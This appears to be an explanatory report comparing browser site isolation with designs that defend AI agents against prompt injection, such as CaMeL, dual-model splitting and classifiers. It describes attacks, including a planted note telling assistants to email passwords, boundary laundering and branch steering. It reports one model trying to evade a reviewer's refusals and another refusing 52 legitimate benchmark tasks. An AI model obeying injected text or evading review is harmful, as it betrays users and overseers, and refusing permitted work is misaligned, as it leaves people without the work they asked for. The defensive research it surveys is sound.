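Safari normally runs each page that a user opens in a separate process. But without site isolation, its WebKit engine loads a frame from another site in the same process as the page around it. Apple tried to stop scripts from reading other data in their process, using defences that don't need extra processes. It limited Safari's timers to steps of one millisecond and shortened the references that scripts use to find objects, so that they reach less memory. It also used "value poisoning", which alters stored values so that code that misreads them gets an unusable address.

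*iLeakage* (Kim, van Schaik and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that got past all of these defences. If someone visited the researchers' page in Safari, the page could open another site and read private data from it. The researchers recovered the contents of an inbox, text messages and Google login details that a password manager had filled in. The attack needed no timer and worked on Macs, iPhones and iPads with their default settings. At the time, Apple required every iPhone browser to use WebKit, Safari's engine, so switching to Chrome on an iPhone would not have helped.

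Kim and colleagues told Apple about the attack in September 2022. They report that their discussions led Apple to significantly change how Safari is divided into processes, and that the changes were available in preview versions when they published.

WebKit's engineers were also working on site isolation. Christensen (2022) submitted an early part of the code, *Load site-isolated cross-origin iframes in their own process*, in December 2022, three months after the researchers contacted Apple. The timing suggests that the attack prompted or hastened the work, but Apple may have planned it already. Wilander (2025) opened a public page for the project, *Process isolation for cross-site frames (Site Isolation)*, in February 2025 and noted that Apple had tracked it internally "for quite some time".

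WebKit's documentation describes a plan to put each site's frames in a separate process, then repair the features this breaks, and then recover the lost performance. In January 2025 the engineers were still repairing features. Most of the remaining bugs came from code that used to reach directly into another frame and no longer could, the same problem Google had with "find in page". To find these bugs, the engineers reuse WebKit's roughly 90,000 layout tests. They run a test inside a frame from another site, first with isolation off and then on, and compare the results.

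A June 2026 WebKit change by Suzuki (2026), *Enable MultiProcessBackForwardCache automatically when Site Isolation is active*, still treated site isolation as a setting that could be on or off, so it was probably not yet the default in Safari. WebKit may end up giving only some sites their own processes. In October 2025, Nham (2025) added an option to isolate certain sites when others share a process, in *Add preference for always isolating some sites*. Chrome does something similar on Android, but the option alone does not show what Apple intends to release.

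### Why the defence took years

The table counts from January 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre. Safari's entry is an inference from WebKit's development records.

| Browser | On by default | Time since disclosure | Sites isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, desktop | May 2018 | 4 months | All |
| Chrome, Android | October 2019 | 21 months | Those where users log in, on phones with at least 2 GB |
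| Firefox, desktop | 2021 | 3 to 4 years | All |
| Firefox, Android | Not by September 2026 | More than 8 years | High-value sites, if the user opts in |
| Safari | Probably not by June 2026 | More than 8 years | Still in development |

Google was first on desktop largely because it started early. Its work took about five years, while Mozilla's took about three from the middle of 2018. Firefox's delay on desktop therefore seems to come mainly from a later start and the amount of engineering involved. That engineering included reducing the memory each process used, which Mozilla chose to do before creating many more processes.

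Limited memory best explains why Chrome on Android isolated only some sites. Google already had a working design on desktop, and it gave the overhead on Android devices as its reason for not isolating every site. Selective isolation let it protect logins without waiting for phones to improve.

Firefox's delay on Android is harder to attribute to memory, since Google had shown in 2019 that isolating sites selectively could add as little as 3–5% to memory use. Mozilla's bug report stayed open for about six years, and developers had assigned it to a milestone called "Future", which suggests that Mozilla gave the work a low priority for much of that time. Since January 2026, concerns about stability and performance seem to have kept isolation off by default.

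Apple's delay more likely reflects how it judged the risk than how much memory site isolation uses. Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because WebKit's engineers had not yet started working on performance in January 2025. Apple may still have put off the project because it expected a slowdown. It kept its lighter defences for more than four years, and the earliest dated site isolation code in this report comes from soon after researchers showed Apple that they could steal private data. The engineering has since taken at least another three and a half years.

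Competition may also have mattered. Maglione warned in 2018 that if Mozilla missed its memory targets, Firefox would be "the only major browser without site isolation". Apple had less reason to worry about falling behind on the iPhone, where rival browsers had to use WebKit and so could not offer stronger isolation than Safari.

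## The case for separating sources inside an agent

In 2018 Chromium's engineers told developers to assume that a hostile page could read everything in its process. Some security researchers want developers of agent hosts to assume, similarly, that once a model has read a stranger's text, the stranger may control whatever the model does next. They argue that developers should therefore design the host so that such a model cannot do much harm, however well its makers have trained it to resist.

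### Why a low failure rate does not satisfy them

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", attributes the problem to hosts joining trusted and untrusted text into one stream. He knows of no reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of the stream and ignore them in another. A detector that catches 99% of known attacks does not reassure him, because an attacker can keep trying until she finds one it misses.

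Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) address this worry with a design rule in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The rule also covers what the agent writes, since a link in its answer can carry private data to an attacker.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that better models will make the rule unnecessary. Researchers have tried for over a decade to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers with altered pictures, and the problem remains open. Language models may turn out differently, but the rule is still needed if a determined attacker can sometimes find words that work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that the rule limits what an agent can do. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees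 while it relies on the current kind of language model, so they recommend agents that do less.

### The dual-model pattern

Suppose a user tells her agent, "Send the report to the address in yesterday's meeting notes." Several other people can edit those notes, and one has added a line telling AI assistants to email the user's saved passwords to an outside address. In an ordinary host, the model might obey that line.

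Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes only to a quarantined model. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes things between them. It would handle the request as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and asks the controller to fetch yesterday's notes and store them as `$NOTES`.
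2. The controller fetches the notes. It tells the privileged model that they are ready but does not show them to it.
3. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to find the address in `$NOTES`.
4. The controller puts the notes into the quarantined model's context and stores the reply as `$ADDRESS`.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to email the report to `$ADDRESS`.
6. The controller fills in the real address and sends the email.

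The line about passwords reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot email anything. The privileged model receives the names `$NOTES` and `$ADDRESS` but not their contents. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that its reply is on the list and then pass it to the privileged model.

An attacker who cannot add a step to the plan can still choose who receives the report. Instead of asking for passwords, a cleverer attacker would write that the report should go to her address. The quarantined model might then return that address, and the controller would send her the report.

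Willison called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that showed untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The solution also doesn't protect a user who pastes hostile text into her own request.

### How CaMeL checks the address

Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out the problem with the address in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. They also introduced a system called CaMeL that addresses it. CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program, in a restricted form of Python, before anyone opens the notes. For this request, the program might look like this:

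```
notes = get_notes(day="yesterday")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Which address should the report go to?",
    notes, output=EmailAddress)
report = get_file(name="report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An interpreter then runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and gives them to the quarantined model, which can return only an email address. As in the dual-model pattern, the injected line cannot add a second email, because the program has only one `send_email` call.

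The interpreter also tags each value with information-flow labels, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities. In CaMeL, these labels also record where the value came from. The interpreter tags `notes` as untrusted because other people could edit the notes. It gives `address` the same tag because it came from the notes.

Before the interpreter sends the email, it checks the tags against a security policy. A policy might let `send_email` run only if the user knows and trusts the recipient. If yesterday's notes contain a colleague's usual address, the email goes out without a prompt, but if they contain an unfamiliar address, the host asks the user to approve the email first. A policy can also stop a confidential report from going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

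This protects the user only as well as the policy does. The attacker could still misdirect the report to another trusted contact, and a busy user might approve a strange address without looking closely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) relays a criticism that the interpreter sometimes misses indirect influence. For example, a program might choose between two recipients based on whether the notes contain a certain word. The chosen recipient can keep a trusted tag even though the choice depended on untrusted text.

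Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. They acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent approvals tire users. Willison regards CaMeL as the first credible defence he has seen, but worries about any design that makes ordinary people think about security policies.

### What CaMeL costs

The usual test for CaMeL is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 legitimate tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel software. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare results for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

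| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attack success rate | 57.7% | 0% |

The first row suggests that CaMeL completes about a third fewer tasks than the undefended agent. This may overstate the loss. Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran the undefended agent themselves but took CaMeL's results from published work, so the setups may differ, and they were promoting a rival defence. Other figures for CaMeL vary with the model and the software version.

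Under attack, CaMeL completed about as many tasks as the undefended agent, because the attacks diverted the undefended agent from its tasks. An agent that often encounters hostile text might therefore complete as many tasks with CaMeL as without it. But most agents probably encounter hostile text rarely, so the first row matters more for them.

Debenedetti and colleagues also report that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as without it. Developers pay for both, so their model bill would nearly triple if they used the same model throughout.

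The averages look worse than the median. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents another rival defence, tested two models on AgentDojo under attack and found that CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds per task with one and 105 with the other. Spotlighting, a simple defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, took 13 and 15 seconds. CaMeL's main agent also used about nine times as many input tokens as spotlighting with the first model and nearly four times as many with the second. CaMeL can retry when a program fails, so a few difficult tasks may account for much of the average.

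*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that developers cut token use and delay by up to half in internal tests by reusing plans for requests they had seen before and replacing the quarantined model with ordinary code when the data had a regular format. The quarantined model can also be smaller and cheaper than the model that writes the plan, because finding an address is easier than writing a program. It might even run on the user's own computer, which would keep her notes away from the company that provides the larger model.

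*Operationalizing CaMeL* also proposes giving the quarantined model several items at once, which saves calls but weakens the separation between them. CaMeL separates trusted text from untrusted text, but it does not separate untrusted sources from each other. If the quarantined model reads ten emails together, a hostile email can change what the model reports about the other nine.

CaMeL also requires someone to describe in advance what every tool returns, because its planner has to write the code that handles a result before seeing one. An ordinary agent can call a tool and work out the format from the result. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who had to add these descriptions to both benchmarks they used, consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. CaMeL's developers had done the same for AgentDojo. The job would be harder for an agent that often encounters unfamiliar tools, or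 one that browses the web, where page formats vary widely.

### Simpler ways to divide an agent

Many agents have narrower jobs and can use simpler designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including the dual-model pattern and CaMeL's approach, and apply them to ten kinds of agent.

| Pattern | What the host does | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results | Requests that the developers did not foresee |
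| Plan then execute | Makes the model fix its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Choosing actions according to earlier results |
| Map-reduce | Gives each document to a separate model call that can return only a restricted answer | Tasks that do not split into one question per document |
| Dual model | Keeps untrusted text in a model that has no tools | Plans that draw on the text itself |
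| Code then execute | Runs a program that the model wrote in advance, as CaMeL does | Steps that the program does not provide for |
| Context minimisation | Removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to the details of the request |

Map-reduce comes closest to separation by source, and it suits the laptop errand well. The host would show each shop's page to a separate model call, which could return only a price and a model number. Ordinary code would then find the cheapest laptop. A hostile review on the second shop's page could falsify that shop's price, but it could not affect the other two shops' results or reach the user's notes.

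The errand becomes harder if the user wants to know which laptop has the best reviews. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that each call rate the reviews under fixed headings, such as "good price" or "easy to use". The user might not know which headings matter, though a model could suggest some before it reads any reviews. The agent would still miss a complaint that fits none of the headings.

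Restricting the tools is not always enough. If an assistant for organising files commits to using only a search command and a move command, injected text could still make it find private files and move them to a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer here to have a separate call read each file and return only a category from a fixed list.

Other designs divide the agent by app. IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025, gives each app its own model context, and its overhead was under 30% on most queries. Dividing by app is coarser than dividing by source, because an email app holds messages from many senders. It also does not specify what may pass from one app to another. In the earlier example, the address still has to pass from the notes app to the email app, and a false address could pass the same way.

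In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested dividing an agent's work by job. They used OpenClaw, one of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues had found to mix trusted and untrusted data, and split an email assistant into a reader and an actor. The reader sees the emails, but its only tool stores a summary. The actor can send email but sees only the summary.

They began with 22,899 different attacks from an earlier public challenge and ran them against a single, undivided agent using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The agent resisted all but 649. Cheng and Tsao then tried those 649 against three defences:

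| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Structured summary, single agent | 92 (14.18%) |
| Separate reader and actor | 2 (0.31%) |
| Both | 0 |

Most of the protection clearly came from the separation. Injected content still appeared in 63.7% of the summaries when both defences were in place, but the actor ignored it, perhaps because the summary had removed the persuasive wording. An attacker who knew the design could write text to survive the summary, and Cheng and Tsao did not test such attacks. Model output also varies from run to run, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second run even without a defence.

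Cheng and Tsao measured only attack success, so their test does not show how much the separation hindered ordinary use. The assistant's legitimate task was to summarise emails, which never required sending one, so taking the email tool away from the reader would not have interfered with it. Asking the assistant to answer emails would be a much harder test.

### When one agent instructs another

In many hosts, one agent now gives parts of a task to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They asked a main agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. One agent read the database, and the main agent had its quarantined model summarise the result. At this point, the instruction had not affected any plan.

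The main agent then wrote the summary into its message to a third agent, which handled notifications. An agent running CaMeL trusts whoever gives it a task, so the third agent's planner read the summary as part of its instructions and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this gap if it includes a tool that returns untrusted data and the agents are free to use one result in a later request.

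The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and data. The receiving planner can read the instruction, and the interpreter prevents the instruction from including anything that came from a tool. The planner can refer to the data only by name.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and on a version of AgentDojo they adapted for several agents. The table shows how many legitimate tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

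| Model | Industrial tasks, no CaMeL | Industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, no CaMeL | AgentDojo tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

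Claude Fable 5's AgentDojo figures cover only 45 of the 97 tasks. The model refused the other 52 even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection.

Most of the loss came from CaMeL itself. On the industrial tasks, running CaMeL separately in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. Newer models generally lost less, which supports the designers' hope that better planners will reduce the loss from isolation. The two strongest models each lost about 20 points on one of the two benchmarks, so Peters-Gill and colleagues' description of their loss as "modest" seems generous. GPT-5.5, for example, lost almost a quarter of the AgentDojo tasks it could otherwise complete.

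These figures also leave out the disruption that security policies would cause. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any, so the interpreter never blocked an email or asked for approval. The losses come only from separating the models and fixing the plan in advance.

Isolation improved security, but less clearly for new models than for old ones. Averaged over the five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks were against GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without added defences, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. In this test, isolation made GPT-5.5 fail an additional fifth of all tasks without measurably improving its security.

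Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as immunity, because the benchmark uses fixed attacks. They cite a large public competition in which people who could adapt their attacks beat every leading model tested. Willison's argument is about such attackers. For the newest models, the case for isolation therefore rests on adaptive attacks, which these benchmarks do not contain.

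### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

CaMeL can plan the email with the report because the user's request implies every step, but many requests do not. If the user says "Do what Anna asks in her last email", the steps depend on the contents of that email. The planner is not allowed to read it, so it cannot write the program.

The same difficulty arises when the text contains no instructions. An agent repairing a program chooses its next step based on the latest error message. An agent searching a database may have to read the first results before deciding whether it needs more. In the laptop errand, a shop's page might show that a newer model has replaced the one the user wanted, and a fixed plan would ignore the new model unless the planner had allowed for a replacement.

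Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on legitimate tasks came from committing to a plan too early. Some of these failures were hard to notice. For example, an agent with no data for the requested period sometimes returned data for a nearby one, and the main agent's program continued as if the dates were correct. A user would probably prefer an error message to an answer about the wrong dates.

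One solution is to write plans that cover more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tries this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This is a hard test because such agents normally look again after every click, whereas here the planner never sees the screen. It writes a program with many conditions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. A quarantined model describes the screen, another quarantined call judges whether the condition holds, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

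These plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of each consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses. The plans CaMeL writes for AgentDojo average 52 lines and 4 branches. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, frontier models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because a detailed plan helped them more than isolation hurt them.

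Attackers can also exploit the plan's branches. A plan that allows for cookie banners will include a step to find and click one. An advertiser could draw a fake banner, and the quarantined model might direct the click there, which would open the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". The attacker cannot add a branch but can influence which one the agent takes. CaMeL's policies help little because, although they can restrict emails by recipient, a click's position on the screen doesn't show what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues instead compared the screen with the page's code and used a second model to check the first one's reading of the screen. They also built attacks designed to get past each of these checks.

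A planner can also work one step at a time. Foerster and colleagues cite Fides, a system that calls its planner again after each action but hides the tools' results from it. The host could give the planner limited information about those results, such as a yes-or-no answer or a category from a fixed list. This makes the plan more flexible, but hostile text can then influence each choice that depends on that information.

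Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose narrowing the agent's job instead. In their safest design for a programming assistant, a quarantined model converts outside documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to perhaps 30 characters. This would probably keep out injected instructions, but also the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant loses little with a fixed plan, because untrusted data should very rarely decide which actions it takes or in what order. One of their examples shows the limits of this claim. A user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender requests. The assistant will always read the email, search the inbox and reply, so the plan can be fixed. But the sender decides what the assistant searches for and receives the result. The researchers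 acknowledge that a hidden instruction could add private information to such a reply.

"Do what Anna asks" is harder still, because the user wants someone else's text to determine the agent's actions. The agent can't follow this instruction without giving some control to Anna, and to anyone who can write an email that appears to come from her. The host can limit the actions that an email may trigger, or show the user Anna's request and wait for the user's approval.

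## The case for a shared context and other defences

A host that keeps everything in one context can easily follow a request such as "Do what Anna asks in her last email", because the model can read the email before it decides what to do. Developers who prefer this arrangement accept that hostile text will sometimes reach the model. They try to make the model unlikely to obey it, and they add checks to limit the damage if it does.

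The main argument for a shared context is that agents are useful because they combine sources. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, gives the example of an agent that collects ingredients on one site and fills a shopping cart on another. In the laptop errand, a model with all three shops' pages in its context might detect that the cheapest laptop has a fault that reviewers mention only on another shop's page. Separate model calls that each return only a price and a model number would leave out the fault.

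Separation also burdens every task, while prompt injection does harm only when an agent encounters an attack and obeys it. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 completed far fewer tasks with separation, and its security did not measurably improve. A user whose agent mostly reads her own files might see tasks fail every week because of separation without ever encountering an attack.

Models are also getting better at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) improved over Opus 4.8 more on prompt injection than in any other area of its agent safety tests. A developer who spends a year rebuilding a host around separation might find that newer models have already removed much of the problem.

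The last argument concerns approvals, which CaMeL requests when its policies cannot settle a case. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists approval fatigue as a typical weakness of systems that keep a person in the loop. According to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has since mid-August 2026 used Auto Mode by default, which replaces permission prompts with an automatic safety check.

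### Training models and marking untrusted text

Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority over instructions in a web page or an email. OpenAI trains its model against attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, so that it learns to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23%. The share of successful attacks therefore fell by a factor of about 18.

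Training costs the model's developer money once and need not make each task slower or more expensive. But companies that build agents on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, so they depend on how well its developer trained it. More training is not always better. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

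The host can also mark untrusted text, a technique called spotlighting. Google uses it for agents in Chrome, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses it too. Spotlighting adds little overhead but gives weak protection by itself. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 57.7% without a defence to 41.7%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 83.0% to 71.7%. Repeating the user's request worked better, cutting attack success to 27.8% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

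Telling the model exactly what to distrust may not help much more. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with an instruction that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise an approval. Seven of ten attacks still succeeded, compared with one of ten on another version of the test pages that labelled the parties more clearly. These samples are small, but they suggest that the protection depends heavily on how a page presents its information.

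### Scanning text and reviewing actions

A classifier is a smaller model or program that scans incoming text for signs of an attack. Chrome's classifier checks each page the agent sees while the main model is choosing its next step, so it should add little delay. If it detects an injection, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot catch everything.

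A sensitive classifier also blocks harmless text. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, one detector reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 8.0%, but the agent completed only 41.5% of its legitimate tasks, half as many as before. On τ-bench, a benchmark of longer conversational tasks, the detector stopped every attack but cut task completion from 51.7% to 6.9%.

Developers have improved on this kind of defence. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker that adapted to the agent's responses and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

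A second model can instead check each action before the agent takes it. Chrome's User Alignment Critic does this and rejects any action that does not serve the user's goal. Suppose the hostile review causes the agent's main model to propose pasting the user's notes into the shop's question form. The critic receives a description of that action but not the page, so the review cannot influence it directly. Comparing laptops does not require sending anyone the user's notes, so the critic would probably reject the action and return it to the main model for a new plan.

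The critic borrows from the dual-model pattern and CaMeL, as Parker acknowledges, but it lets the main model read everything. Its narrow view means it can miss an attack. If the review makes the agent record a false price, the critic sees only a request to save a note about laptops, which is what the user asked for. Each check also takes another model call. OpenAI likewise monitors all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

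The agent must also respect the reviewer's decision. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a second model reviews commands that would run outside a restricted area and can refuse them. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying a similar command again, while its successor, Astra, never tried to get around one.

### Asking the user

Chrome asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Asking only at these points takes less of the user's attention, but the agent or the host then has to recognise which actions need confirmation.

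To measure the effect of confirmations, OpenAI gave its models office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and data leaks.

| Model | Unwanted outcomes without a confirmation policy | Unwanted outcomes with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented more than half of Sol's errors but few of Astra's. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). Most of these tests measure a model's own mistakes rather than its response to hostile text, so they provide little evidence about injection. They do support the developers' view that approvals become less useful as models improve.

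An approval also protects the user only if the agent cannot give it for her. Many websites ask an account holder to click a button before another company can access her account, on the assumption that a person will click it. Hossen placed misleading text on pages that agents had to read. In all 73 runs without a defence, the agents approved an outsider's access or registered an outside address to receive account data.

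### Published attack rates for 2026 models

Several developers now publish results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. The benchmark measures how often at least one attack succeeds within a set number of attempts. The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Gemini and Nemotron figures come from a tracker that Gray Swan launched late in 2026, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

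| Model | Who published the result | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Anthropic | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan | 15 | 94.3% |

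GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different rates, so the two companies probably used different sets of attacks or different settings. Small gaps between rows therefore mean little, though large ones are harder to dismiss. The worst result came from a model that anyone can download and run. Trained resistance helps only if an agent's developer chooses a model that has it.

Anthropic also runs its own browser test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The article adds that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

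Results for earlier models show that a single success rate is hard to interpret without the task setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

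Gray Swan's benchmark is also limited because its attacks predate Astra, which appeared in September. OpenAI describes its version as 1,810 selected attacks from public contests held in early 2026, and people wrote them against the models of that time. Fifteen attempts in this test are 15 draws from that existing collection, whereas a real attacker could study Astra and write something new. Gray Swan keeps its tracker's test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but that does not solve this problem.

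### A cheaper rival to CaMeL

In October 2025, Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed two filters, or "firewalls", between an agent and its tools. The Sanitizer is a model call that takes the user's request and a tool's output, and rewrites the output without any suspicious instructions. The main model sees only the rewritten version. The Minimizer removes information that a tool does not need from what the agent sends it. In the laptop errand, the Sanitizer should delete the hostile instruction from the shop's page. If it failed, the Minimizer could still remove the user's notes from the question form.

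The Sanitizer resembles a quarantined model, but it passes free text to a model that has tools, so anything it misses reaches the shared context. In return, developers need no special interpreter, security policies or descriptions of what each tool returns. The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
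|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

The Sanitizer matched CaMeL's security and completed about 20 more tasks in every hundred. On two parts of AgentDojo, it finished the tests in 3,348 seconds, compared with 8,417 for CaMeL. The Minimizer made the agent less useful because it sometimes removed information that the task required.

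The saving in tokens is less clear. The Sanitizer rewrites every tool result, so it used 2.67 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, almost the same increase as CaMeL's. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer used about half as many input tokens as the undefended agent. This is surprising for a defence that adds model calls, and the figure may cover only the Sanitizer's own calls.

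Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on four benchmarks, but their tables show that 16.3% of attacks on Agent Security Bench succeeded against the Sanitizer. They attribute these successes to the benchmark, which counts a harmless action as a successful attack if the agent used the attacker's tool to perform it.

They also argue that such benchmarks are too easy, and their corrections changed some results. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools on the agent whether or not it had chosen them. When the researchers stopped this, attack success against an undefended agent fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. In AgentDojo, some injected text replaced information that the agent needed, such as the amount of a bill, so no agent could have finished the task. Correcting this and some overly strict scoring raised the undefended agent's task completion under one attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

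Their most serious complaint is that the attacks are weak and use fixed, recognisable formats, so a defence can stop all of them and still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. They built stronger attacks, including some that a model wrote using information about the defence and revised over ten rounds of feedback. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from zero to 30.0%. PromptArmor, a rival defence that uses a model to find and delete injections, had a published rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, but the stronger attacks raised it to 75.5% on the Slack tasks.

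Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the successes against the Sanitizer as limited, since the attacker needed much more effort. That is fair as a comparison with PromptArmor, but 30% is a poor result for an agent that can send messages. They give no result for CaMeL under the same attacks, but it should be less vulnerable to an attacker's choice of words, because it fixes the plan before any model reads them.

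### When the attacker adapts

Attackers can wait until a defence is public and then study it. The 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, is named for this advantage. Human attackers have since had the same advantage against newer models.

The largest test was a public contest in which people tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, analysed the results in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. They report that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that none of the models resisted them all. Resisting every one of so many attacks is a very demanding standard, and failing to meet it does not imply that any one attack was likely to work.

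Claude Code's Auto Mode did much better against a prepared test than against a determined attacker. Heaton reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of trials. It never told the agent to do anything harmful, so a model trained to reject hostile instructions had none to reject. Heaton thinks the original score supported a much narrower claim than readers might assume, but does not think it was dishonest.

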